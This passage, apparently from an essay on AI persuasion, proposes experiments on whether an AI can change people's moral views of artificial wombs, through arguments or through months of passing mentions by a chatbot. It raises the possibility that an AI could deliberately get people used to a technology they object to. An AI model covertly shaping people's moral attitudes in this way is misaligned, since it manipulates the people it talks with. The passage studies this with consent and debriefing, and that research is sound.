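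The hospital could also check whether its system's success depends on the evidence. It could ask volunteers to talk with a version that argues for artificial wombs or one that argues against them, then explain the full experiment to them afterward. If both versions changed people's views equally, agreement with either would reflect the system's skill more than the merits of artificial wombs. If the case for artificial wombs were more convincing even when both sides were argued with equal skill, that would be better evidence of what patients would endorse.

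None of these experiments tested whether an AI could deliberately get people used to a technology they object to. The conversations included claims, so any effect of familiarity was mixed with the effect of information. The writing experiments included genetically modified organisms as a topic but did not separate the effects of repeated exposure and argument. Nearly all the AI studies measured attitudes to policies and social questions rather than moral judgments of a technology.

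To fill this gap, researchers could use the design described earlier, which varies information and exposure separately. They would recruit people who think artificial wombs are wrong, and a chatbot would provide the exposure by mentioning artificial wombs in passing for several months. At the end and again a year later, the researchers would ask everyone whether artificial wombs are wrong. Participants would have to consent to being influenced without knowing the subject in advance, so the researchers could perhaps describe a range of possible topics beforehand and explain the purpose afterward.
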